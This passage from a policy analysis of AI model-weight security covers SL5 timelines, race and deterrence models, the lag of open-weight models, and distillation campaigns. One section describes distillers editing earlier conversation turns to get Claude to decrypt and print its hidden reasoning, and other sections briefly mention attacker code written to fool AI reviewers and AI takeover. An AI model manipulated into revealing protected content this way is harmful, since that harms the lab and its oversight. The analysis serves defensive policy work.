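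Their historical examples include one case where a rival raced and one where rivals did not. When the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States was close behind and began a race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not start a race because they did not know how far it had got. These cases illustrate the model, but a few chosen examples are not enough to test it.

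Neither study models a thief who becomes more capable by stealing. But in Armstrong and colleagues' version where everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. If enmity is 1, shrinking the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.2. Theft that shrinks the lead therefore makes the leader less careful, as supporters of security say.

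The same formula shows when the sceptics could be right. A state that expects to steal the winner's model loses less by coming second, which has much the same effect as lowering enmity, e. Suppose e falls from 1 to 0.5. If the lead stays at 0.6, the leader can be completely safe. If theft also cuts the lead to 0.2, the safety level is 0.4, lower than the 0.6 it would have been without theft. Theft therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces e proportionally more than it reduces the lead. The sceptics' case is strongest if spies wait until somebody has won, but real spies have no reason to wait, and the case is weakest if they steal repeatedly during the race.

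Theft may also bring new competitors into the race. In the older model, with e = 1, μ = 2 and everyone fully informed, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a related danger when the losing state also runs risky tests. Each state then controls less of the total risk, so it has less reason to be careful. Both results favour preventing theft, although in the older model extra teams make the race safer in some conditions where teams know only their own capabilities.

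Hostility matters again in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states competing over a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state leaves the technology alone unless it catches up with the leader, which theft could let it do. But between bitter enemies, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the finding, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, so a leader with excellent security might face a more reckless opponent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in an idealised game.

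A leader might also be able to persuade a rival to stay out by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the rival agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a bargain needs security, because a rival won't give anything up for discoveries it can steal.

### Keeping out terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer the most developed alternative to top-level security in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that no great power will let another gain overwhelming superiority through AI, because a rival with a far more powerful system could threaten everyone else, or endanger everyone by losing control of it. They therefore expect other states to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after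 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state would start by spying on a rival's AI project and could move on to covertly sabotaging a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks, and wider hostilities. A state that expects this response should be deterred from seeking AI dominance. But the threat works only while rivals can see and attack each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the superpowers signed because a state protected from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. They would like similar understandings against fortifying AI data centres.

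They therefore reject SL5 as a goal. Protecting labs against the most capable states could take years, and they think it would be ineffective and self-destructive. Like Brundage, they worry about losing foreign researchers, and they write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Moving the remaining staff to an isolated site would also alarm other governments. They want labs to be secure enough to withstand well-funded terrorist groups and employees who might release a model out of conviction, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. If a model could help build weapons of mass destruction, they think its public release could be far worse than its theft by a superpower, because anyone could then use it.

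Mutual access between governments is much easier to defend if other thieves can't steal the weights. In the LessWrong thread, the sceptic suggested that a small group could do little with stolen weights, since dangerous uses would need hundreds of millions of dollars of computing power. Another commenter replied that a group seeking a biological weapon would need only enough computing power to extract the recipe.

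Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose letting governments steal models freely. They treat the theft of weights as equal in seriousness to covert sabotage and more serious than ordinary spying. For routine reassurance, they prefer inspections modeled on the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries make unarmed flights over each other's territory. They also suggest AI inspectors that would examine a lab's code on site and report only whether it was breaking agreed limits. This might let labs prove what a model can do without revealing how it works, but they call the idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspector.

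It may be hard in practice to keep terrorists out while leaving states a way in. Many defences, such as tight limits on who can read the weights, hinder both. Also, if a foreign government steals a model, the model is then only as safe as that government's computers, so terrorists could still get it through a second theft or a leak.

The deterrence view also conflicts with Thiergart's argument that labs need protection from sabotage, because Hendrycks and colleagues count sabotage as a restraint on reckless projects. Who is right depends partly on whether states would sabotage only projects that threaten everyone, or would use sabotage to hold back ordinary competitors too. Deterrence also fails if a state notices a dangerous project too late or attacks a harmless one by mistake.

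Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of a fortified data centre could frighten a rival. A crash programme to reach SL5 just before a decisive model arrives would be especially provocative, because the rival would have a strong reason to steal or sabotage the model before the defences were finished. Labs could probably reduce that risk by building the defences earlier, while their models were not yet worth attacking.

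## Whether security can arrive before the models that need it

To have its defences ready in time, a lab needs to know roughly when to start building them. That depends on when a model will exist that a leading state would make a top-priority target, and on how long it takes to build protection against an attack by a state that determined. Both are uncertain by years, and the gap between the time available and the time needed affects which security work is worth doing now.

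### How long SL5 takes to build

Jeffrey Ladish runs the research group Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said RAND's work suggested that some of the research and development for SL5 might take as long as five years. Later in the talk, he used five years for reaching SL5 as a whole. He said he did not know enough to judge RAND's figure and hoped somebody would prove it wrong.

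Later figures are mostly lower, but several are goals. The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and is aiming for 2028 or 2029, three to four years later. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that American government agencies spend two to three years developing the necessary tools. Nevo also writes that if national security depended on keeping hostile states out tomorrow, the country would still be years away from being able to do so. Based on conversations with security specialists, Stein-Perlman thought doing the work in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. Dan Braun, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks frontier companies are at least several years from even a reduced version of RAND's SL5 measures.

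Nobody has built an SL5 lab, so none of these figures comes from experience. Some experts doubt that anyone can build one. Two years looks like the minimum, and five is reasonable for planning. In May 2025 Thiergart said that labs were not on track to have the option of SL5. Her group has since started building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme where she is a mentor.

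Some security work is faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says that labs could make some improvements fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities "would likely take years". The quick measures mostly change how a lab uses equipment it already has. Within months, a lab could probably take weights off laptops, install software updates faster and cut the number of people who can read the weights. It can also hire more security staff. Ladish said that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen in early 2024.

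Chips are among the slowest parts of SL5 to develop. An AI chip should decrypt a model only inside itself and block access from the rest of the computer, even if an intruder controls it. Designers have to include these features before a chip goes into production, so Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to approach manufacturers while the chip is still being designed. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chip makers do not plan for physical attacks.

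*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about hardware for enforcing limits on the use of AI chips, roughly estimates that adding new features to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. It adds another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier development. A lab that wants SL5 can mostly ignore the second delay, because it can run its most sensitive models on new chips and use the old ones for other work.

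In 2024 RAND recommended developing a device that holds model weights and lets staff use them only through a narrow interface. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues still listed a tamper-resistant weight module as something for the field to design and build. If the five years are counted from RAND's report, this part of the work has made little progress.

Secure buildings also take a long time to construct. The draft standard specifies windowless rooms with shielding against stray radio signals, included from the start where possible. Nevo writes that no existing site can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. The proposed programme starts with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models without training new ones from scratch. A full-scale data centre, costing tens of billions of dollars, would follow. *After Mythos*, a policy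 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a similar small pilot to find out whether advanced security is feasible and what it costs.

Software and staff habits can also take years to change. Braun points out that researchers at a lab use a huge number of outside programs, many probably maintained by one person in their spare time. The lab could write its own replacements, but a new program with few users tends to have more undiscovered flaws than a popular one. Staff also have to stop gossiping about their work, which Braun describes as a popular pastime in the AI industry.

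### When the models might exist

The available forecasts do not directly cover when a state will make a particular model its top target. The nearest substitutes are forecasts of automated AI research, the stage the draft SL5 standard is mainly meant for.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives median forecasts of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder, an AI system that could do all the programming at a leading AI project. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which would need skills beyond programming. Thiergart and colleagues also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that one generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next by itself. OpenAI's date is a goal rather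 than a forecast, and both OpenAI and Anthropic benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a much later median expert forecast for AGI of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80 per cent likely. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could do most of a lab's research long before it could outperform the best lawyers and teachers, so this forecast doesn't contradict the others as much as the dates suggest.

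A model that can attack computer systems may be worth stealing before any of these dates. OpenAI's safety policy has a Critical level for hacking, which includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra the first model it has put at that level. If a state with its own skilled hackers would spend up to a billion dollars to steal such a model, SL5 is already late, but it is hard to know whether one would.

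### Comparing the two dates

Suppose a lab starts work on SL5 in December 2026. The table compares three possible lengths of programme with the forecasts.

| Length | Ready in | If an automated coder arrives in mid-2028 | If it arrives in mid-2030 | If only AGI matters, in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | December 2028 | 6 months late | 18 months early | About 21 years early |
| 3 years | December 2029 | 18 months late | 6 months early | About 20 years early |
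| 5 years | December 2031 | 3½ years late | 18 months late | About 18 years early |

Even the two-year programme would finish nine months after OpenAI's target date of March 2028. A lab that only prepares the option of moving to SL5 could also need up to six months to put it into effect, so it would have to decide to do so before the dangerous model was finished.

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is 50 per cent likely to have happened. Someone whose median is mid-2030 may still see a good chance that the automated coder arrives after 2031, in which case the five-year programme would be ready for it. Even if security came too late for the automated coder, it would protect later models, which may be more dangerous.

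### Why shorter timelines can lower the priority

The sooner dangerous models arrive, the more a lab should spend on quick security measures. This is less true of a five-year programme, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a hostile state has a 40 per cent chance each year of stealing a dangerous model until SL5 is ready, and no chance afterwards, and that the first theft does all the damage.

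If the model arrives in mid-2028, a five-year programme begun in December 2026 leaves it exposed for three and a half years, with an 83 per cent chance of theft. Starting a year later raises this to 90 per cent, so the earlier start lowers the risk by only seven percentage points. If the model arrives at the end of 2031, the earlier start removes the risk completely, while a year's delay leaves a 40 per cent chance of theft. If the model arrives in 2050, a year's delay does not change the risk.

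In the mid-2028 case, the lab would do better with quick measures. If stricter access rules cut the yearly chance of theft from 40 to 30 per cent, the chance over the three and a half years falls from 83 to 71 per cent. That 12-point reduction is bigger than the one from starting the long programme a year earlier. If the model is only months away, even quick measures may not be ready, and the money might do more good if spent on testing the model's behaviour or preparing a government to respond.

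If the models that need strong security are decades away, a lab gains by waiting to buy secure hardware. Chips bought in 2030 would be useless for frontier work well before 2050, and a later design could use whatever engineers had learned in the meantime. A lab might still fund cheap research into secure hardware, because the findings would stay useful after those chips were obsolete.

Most people are uncertain about these dates. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance to mid-2028, 40 per cent to the end of 2031 and 30 per cent to 2050 should expect to lose about 18 points from a year's delay, 16 of them from the middle case. So someone who thinks very short timelines are quite likely still has a good reason to start construction now, as long as they give some weight to the early 2030s.

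The result also depends on one theft being enough to do the full damage. If each theft does limited damage, perhaps because the stolen model soon becomes outdated, then each year without protection adds about the same harm. A year's delay therefore does as much harm in the mid-2028 case as in the 2031 case, and very short timelines no longer weaken the argument for the long programme.

### Whether AI can speed up the work

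These estimates may be too pessimistic because AI could help with security work. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to develop AI that writes more secure code and to use AI to audit systems at scale. This could help labs secure the enormous amount of software they depend on.

How much time AI saves depends on whether software work delays the programme. Suppose a lab needs two years of software work and then three years of construction. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the total falls from five years to 3.2. But if the lab does both jobs at the same time, the programme takes three years with or without AI, because construction takes that long. This is why Stein-Perlman wants companies to work first on the parts that AI will not speed up much.

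Attackers will have similar tools. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, which many servers run. Finding such a flaw could help a defender repair it or an attacker exploit it. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster because defenders often have to test them, get approval and coordinate with others. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker could write code designed to fool the AI that reviews it.

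### What strict security does to research

Strict security also slows down the work it protects. Braun argues that many people in AI underestimate how much, and that safety research may suffer more than work on making models more capable. Much current safety research consists of experiments on the strongest available model, such as testing different kinds of safety training or looking for gaps in the system that monitors it. These experiments require wide access to the model, which strict security takes away. Researchers would also wait for approvals, see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with.

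The draft SL5 standard keeps models in its most protected areas, isolated parts of the network called weight enclaves. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because someone has to test and approve every program first. A hardware limit on outgoing data stops large results from leaving, unless staff carry them out on encrypted drives. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, which might rule out training a model across several sites.

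These rules would hinder interpretability research most, because it studies a model's internal workings and so needs direct access to the weights. Other safety work might suffer less, since the draft lets researchers query a model from outside the enclave and lets AI systems run unreviewed experiments in confined areas elsewhere on the secure network. A team that only needs the model's answers could probably continue much as before, as long as it could work on that network.

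No one has a good measurement of the total slowdown. Braun expects it to be large, while Aschenbrenner allowed for a loss of only 10 per cent in his argument. Ladish guessed that SL5 would also take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate.

Suppose a leader has a 12-month lead and plans to spend all of it on safety research. If strict security slows that research by a third, the lab gets eight months' worth of work. Without strict security, suppose it gets the full 12 months' worth unless a rival steals the model, and none if that happens. Strict security then yields more safety research on average if the chance of theft without it is above one in three. If the slowdown is 10 per cent, the threshold falls to one in ten. Braun thinks the slowdown is well worth accepting for a technology that could cause extreme harm.

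### Pausing in a crisis

If a lab has done none of the slow work when it discovers that its newest model needs SL5, it can continue with weak protection or pause for years to build better defences. A pause that long would be very hard to maintain, particularly if rivals kept working. Nevo's pilot sites would offer a third option, because they could also be used in an emergency to protect a model if the lab discovered the need only after training it. The lab could run its model there but could not train the next one from scratch.

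Preparation makes the interruption much shorter. A lab that already had the chips, buildings and staff would need months instead of years, and might keep working for part of that time. Nevo argues that developing these tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because a lab can leave the most restrictive ones switched off until it needs them. This avoids most of the slowdown in research until then, although someone still has to pay for the buildings.

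A forced pause probably wouldn't usefully slow the race if only one lab stopped, because that lab could lose a six-month lead in six months. The pause would also come when safety researchers most needed to study the new model, and the move to a secure site might cut off their access. A pause would be more useful if every leading lab stopped together and safety teams kept working. Neither is likely in a crisis unless the labs and governments have arranged it beforehand.

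### What the companies plan

In mid-2025 Stein-Perlman compared the published safety policies of three leading companies and found that they planned only about SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI:

- Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for the point where people were basically no longer involved in AI research, and roughly SL3 slightly before that. It presented these levels as recommendations for the whole industry.
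- OpenAI had a security standard for models with High capabilities, which Stein-Perlman thought sounded like SL2 or slightly better. It said that it would define a standard for Critical models later.
- Anthropic said that it had put in place a standard meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted it. It promised that a later standard would protect against states, without saying how.

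Stein-Perlman expected the companies themselves would want SL5 by the time AI sped up their staff's work tenfold. He did not think they were on track for it, and he doubted they would follow even their existing policies.

Some of this is now out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI has reached the Critical level that Stein-Perlman thought sounded very high. There are also signs of interest in SL5. The draft standard lists the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic as contributors, though it notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Firmer evidence would be a signed order for secure chips or a building under construction, since a lab cannot speed up either one later.

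## How far ahead of open models the leaders are

Even if a lab gets its defences ready in time, the weights they protect may soon lose their value. If anyone will be able to download an equally capable model in four months, a thief who steals the lab's weights today gains only a four-month head start. A short lead over open-weight models therefore limits the harm a theft can do, which is a reason to spend less on protecting weights.

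The cap limits how long the thief has an advantage, but four months might be enough to design a biological weapon, or to break into networks that a government can then exploit for years. A spy who stays inside the lab can also steal every new model, so the thief never has to wait for an open one.

### Why a short lead can also argue for security

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from a short lead. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and reports on AI risk, quotes him as saying the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts".

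Both readings can be right, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose each of the first four months of a lead lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, because the leader spends them on its most urgent safety work, and each later month lowers it by half a point. A theft that erases a four-month lead then raises the risk by eight points, while one that erases a 24-month lead raises it by 18. But if a theft shortens either lead by just two months, the risk rises by four points with the four-month lead and by one point with the 24-month lead.

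The cap is therefore the better guide when a theft, perhaps of model weights, could erase the whole lead at once. Sacks's reading fits slower losses, such as leaked methods that bring a rival a month or two closer. His reading also assumes that the leader would use the time well.

### What the measurements show

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking ability. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models*, from the team behind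 the WeirdML benchmark, compared results from 17 benchmarks. The newest figure comes from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

| Source | What it compared | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
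| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | 2026 | 6½ months |
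| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because groups decide in different ways whether an open model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times to allow for chance, and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This generous test gives a lag of four months, which grows to six if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher.

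On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI has fewer of these long tests and considers them weaker evidence. The long tests also have no defenders. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so their real ability may be slightly higher.

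The WeirdML team used a simpler method. They measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given benchmark score and an open model doing so. The lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot easily see, as on public ones, probably because open developers train their models to do well on public tests. The team suspects that the gap in everyday work is larger still, because closed labs have more customers and more varied data to learn from. But the lag on private benchmarks may be overstated. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make them perform slightly worse, and some closed developers have had access to parts of the supposedly private tests.

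AISI found that the gap between the leaders and open models had narrowed for hacking since 2025, while the WeirdML team found that it had widened overall since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

All these figures measure how old the closed models are that today's open models can match. A thief's advantage depends instead on how long open models will take to match today's closed ones, which nobody can measure yet. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on one index, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead. AISI also warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

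### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public comparisons leave out models that a lab has finished but not released. Epoch AI lists this as one reason its figure may be too low, since leading labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. OpenAI, for example, had a research model that it used only internally, and it traced a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, mainly to that model.

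Suppose a lab uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, and open developers match it four months after release. A thief who takes the weights on the day training ends gets them ten months before an equal open model exists. A simple sum gives the thief's head start:

months before release + months from release to an equal open model − months before the theft − months needed to get the copy running

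If the thief steals the model two months after training and needs another month to get it running, the head start is 6 + 4 − 2 − 1, or seven months. A thief who steals the model on release day and can run it immediately gets a four-month head start. If open models take ten months to catch up, as the longest lag on private benchmarks suggests, the maximum head start rises from ten months to 16. The six months of internal use is an assumption, and the real figure varies from model to model. Labs could resolve much of this uncertainty by telling a government evaluator when they finish each model and how capable it is.

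The calculation suggests that a lab should guard a model's weights most closely between the end of training and release, and that it can spend less on protecting them as the model ages. Once an equally capable open model exists, the lab can drop the strictest measures, provided that the weights do not reveal methods its rivals still lack.

The cap also depends on who the thief is. Chinese companies make the leading open models, and the WeirdML team found almost the same lag since mid-2024 when it counted only Chinese open models. For a Chinese lab, waiting for an equal open model is therefore nearly the same as waiting for its own industry to catch up. A small group may lack the computers to run a large open model, and a stolen model of the same size would be just as hard to run. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips for its open model Kimi K3.

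### Copying a model through its answers

Open models are close behind partly because their developers learn from closed ones. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and researchers estimate that this alone should put China about 13 months behind, but the measured lag is only half that. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, closes roughly half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

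In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, buy access through a grey market of resellers, and use software that automatically switches routes when a lab blocks one.

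This advisory's account of DeepSeek's distillation doesn't match the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period the agencies give.

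Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also found a reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the distillers' questions with those of ordinary customers. On 30 September OpenAI reported a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked its core to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has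 previously denied developing its models through distillation.

These numbers measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, though Anthropic could not measure them precisely. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, arguing that the benefits vary widely between skills and that most distillation just uses a model to clean up existing training data. It accepts that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster if the lab has no good training process of its own.

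### Anthropic's new defences

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, because it shows a student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning before sending it to customers, whose software returns it with each new message so that Claude can continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers got round the encryption by editing the earlier part of a conversation, which could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic's system now rejects a request if the earlier messages have been changed.

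The check applies to every developer account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to new accounts on several others. Some honest customers have to rewrite their software, especially if it shortens long conversations while they are still in progress.

In October 2026 Anthropic claimed that its safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 per cent, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The measures include bans, usage caps and a classifier that flags attempts to extract reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic admits turning away significant revenue.

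The claim is plausible, but Anthropic measured its own success and can count only the extraction it detects. Distillers can also switch to another lab's models. IBTimes UK repeats a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. No public technical evidence confirms this. If it is true, Anthropic's success protected the American lead much less than the 90 to 99 per cent figure suggests.

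### Whether distillation makes weights less worth guarding

If a rival can close half the gap by querying a released model, it gains less from stealing that model's weights. A lab might then do more good by screening its customers than by adding another layer of defence around its weights.

But a rival cannot distill a model that only the lab's own staff can use. If the rival wants that model before release, theft may be the only way to get it. Stolen weights also give the rival all of the model's abilities, while distillation copies only some of them. Distillation therefore mainly weakens the case for guarding released models.

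Distillation also gives a lab more to protect. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise labs to look for suspicious accounts, share information with other companies and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. That work requires fraud investigators more than secure buildings. If a lab does alter answers, an honest customer whom it wrongly suspects may get worse answers without knowing it.

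Stopping distillation would make it more important to guard model weights. If the estimates from 80,000 Hours are right and every American lab could stop distillation, Chinese labs' lag might grow from six and a half months to about 13. Stealing a model's weights on release day would then save a rival twice as much time. Rivals who could no longer copy a model through its answers would also have more reason to steal its weights, so a lab that stops distillation should expect more theft attempts.

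### Who is delayed when a lab withholds a model

Keeping weights private also keeps them from defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to ask when this cost outweighs the benefit. A lab has a model useful for both attack and defence, and can do one of four things:

- keep it behind controlled access
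- give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later
- publish the weights at once with safeguards
- publish them at once with almost none

While the lab withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so a group's chance of having one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The rate combines every route, including theft, distillation, independent development and rival releases. In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Publishing the weights at once would raise both to 100 per cent, a larger increase for defenders.

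Withholding weights therefore gives adversaries better access than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster. That alone does not make publication the better choice, because publication also helps opportunistic attackers who could not have found a substitute themselves, and because nobody can recall published weights.

Commey takes these rates as given, but better lab security would lower the adversaries' rate by closing one route. Suppose theft alone would give them the model at a rate of 0.25 a year, or once in four years on average. The formula then shows how much perfect protection against theft would achieve:

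| Average wait for a substitute without theft | Chance within a year, with theft possible | Chance within a year, without theft | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 36% | 18% | 18 points |
| 17 months | 61% | 50% | 11 points |
| 6 months | 89% | 86% | 3 points |

This is another form of the cap on the value of theft, since stopping theft changes little when adversaries would soon find a substitute anyway. But the calculation treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, so it leaves out the harm a thief could do with a model slightly better than any open one.

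Giving selected defenders the model first works only if they can install protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the lab publishes the weights. In Commey's main example, defenders need about five months on average. If the lab publishes the weights after four months, defenders succeed about 50 per cent of the time, and removing the assumed risk of theft raises this only to 51 per cent. If the lab waits a year, they succeed 70 per cent of the time, even if theft remains possible.

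The selected-defenders plan comes out slightly ahead in the main example, with a delay of 1.72 years before publication. But Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44 per cent, selected defenders first in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and publication with almost no safeguards in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they change a good deal with the range of inputs. Controlled access was best in only 8 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32 per cent with wider ones. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe, so one of the most important things to find out is how many people would misuse a public model.

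### Six months of warning

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts closed models about six months ahead of open ones and expects that gap to continue. He argues that if the leading labs learn to align their models, those models will have six months to warn people about dangerous open ones and help plan a response. He also thinks people with open weights can use a model but cannot easily improve on it, because they lack a frontier lab's computing power.

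He therefore remains neutral about banning open-weight models. He expects criminals to misuse them, but thinks governments will react strongly after the first serious harm, so campaigning for a ban now would waste political support. A superintelligence trying to take over would give no such warning, so he thinks people must prepare for it in advance.

Open models already have some of the skills such criminals would want. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that the Firefox browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users.

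Alexander's argument works less well for stolen models. When a developer releases open weights, everyone knows the model is available and can start preparing. A victim may not notice a theft for months, and the thief has no reason to announce it. Alexander accepts that his view could fail if AI made biological attacks vastly more effective before anyone had tried a smaller attack. A secret theft makes that more likely, because a terrorist group that had only today's open models could suddenly have the best closed one.

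## What state attackers can do and whether labs can stop them

To benefit from secretly stealing a lab's best model, a thief has to get the file out unnoticed and then use it. The people who most fear such a theft think governments could already do it, and that the stolen file would make a government nearly as capable as the lab. Those who want to spend heavily on security also think money and effort could prevent the theft. But someone can fear the theft without believing it is preventable. A person who thinks a determined state can steal any model, whatever the lab does, takes the threat very seriously but has little reason to pay for better security.

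### Why no one has confirmed a theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. Around 1 October 2026, a Reuters report on letters from the American congressman Ro Khanna still described the known cases as few. RAND had counted one or two leaks of leading models by 2024, but a leak is not necessarily a theft, since someone who was allowed to have the model can leak it.

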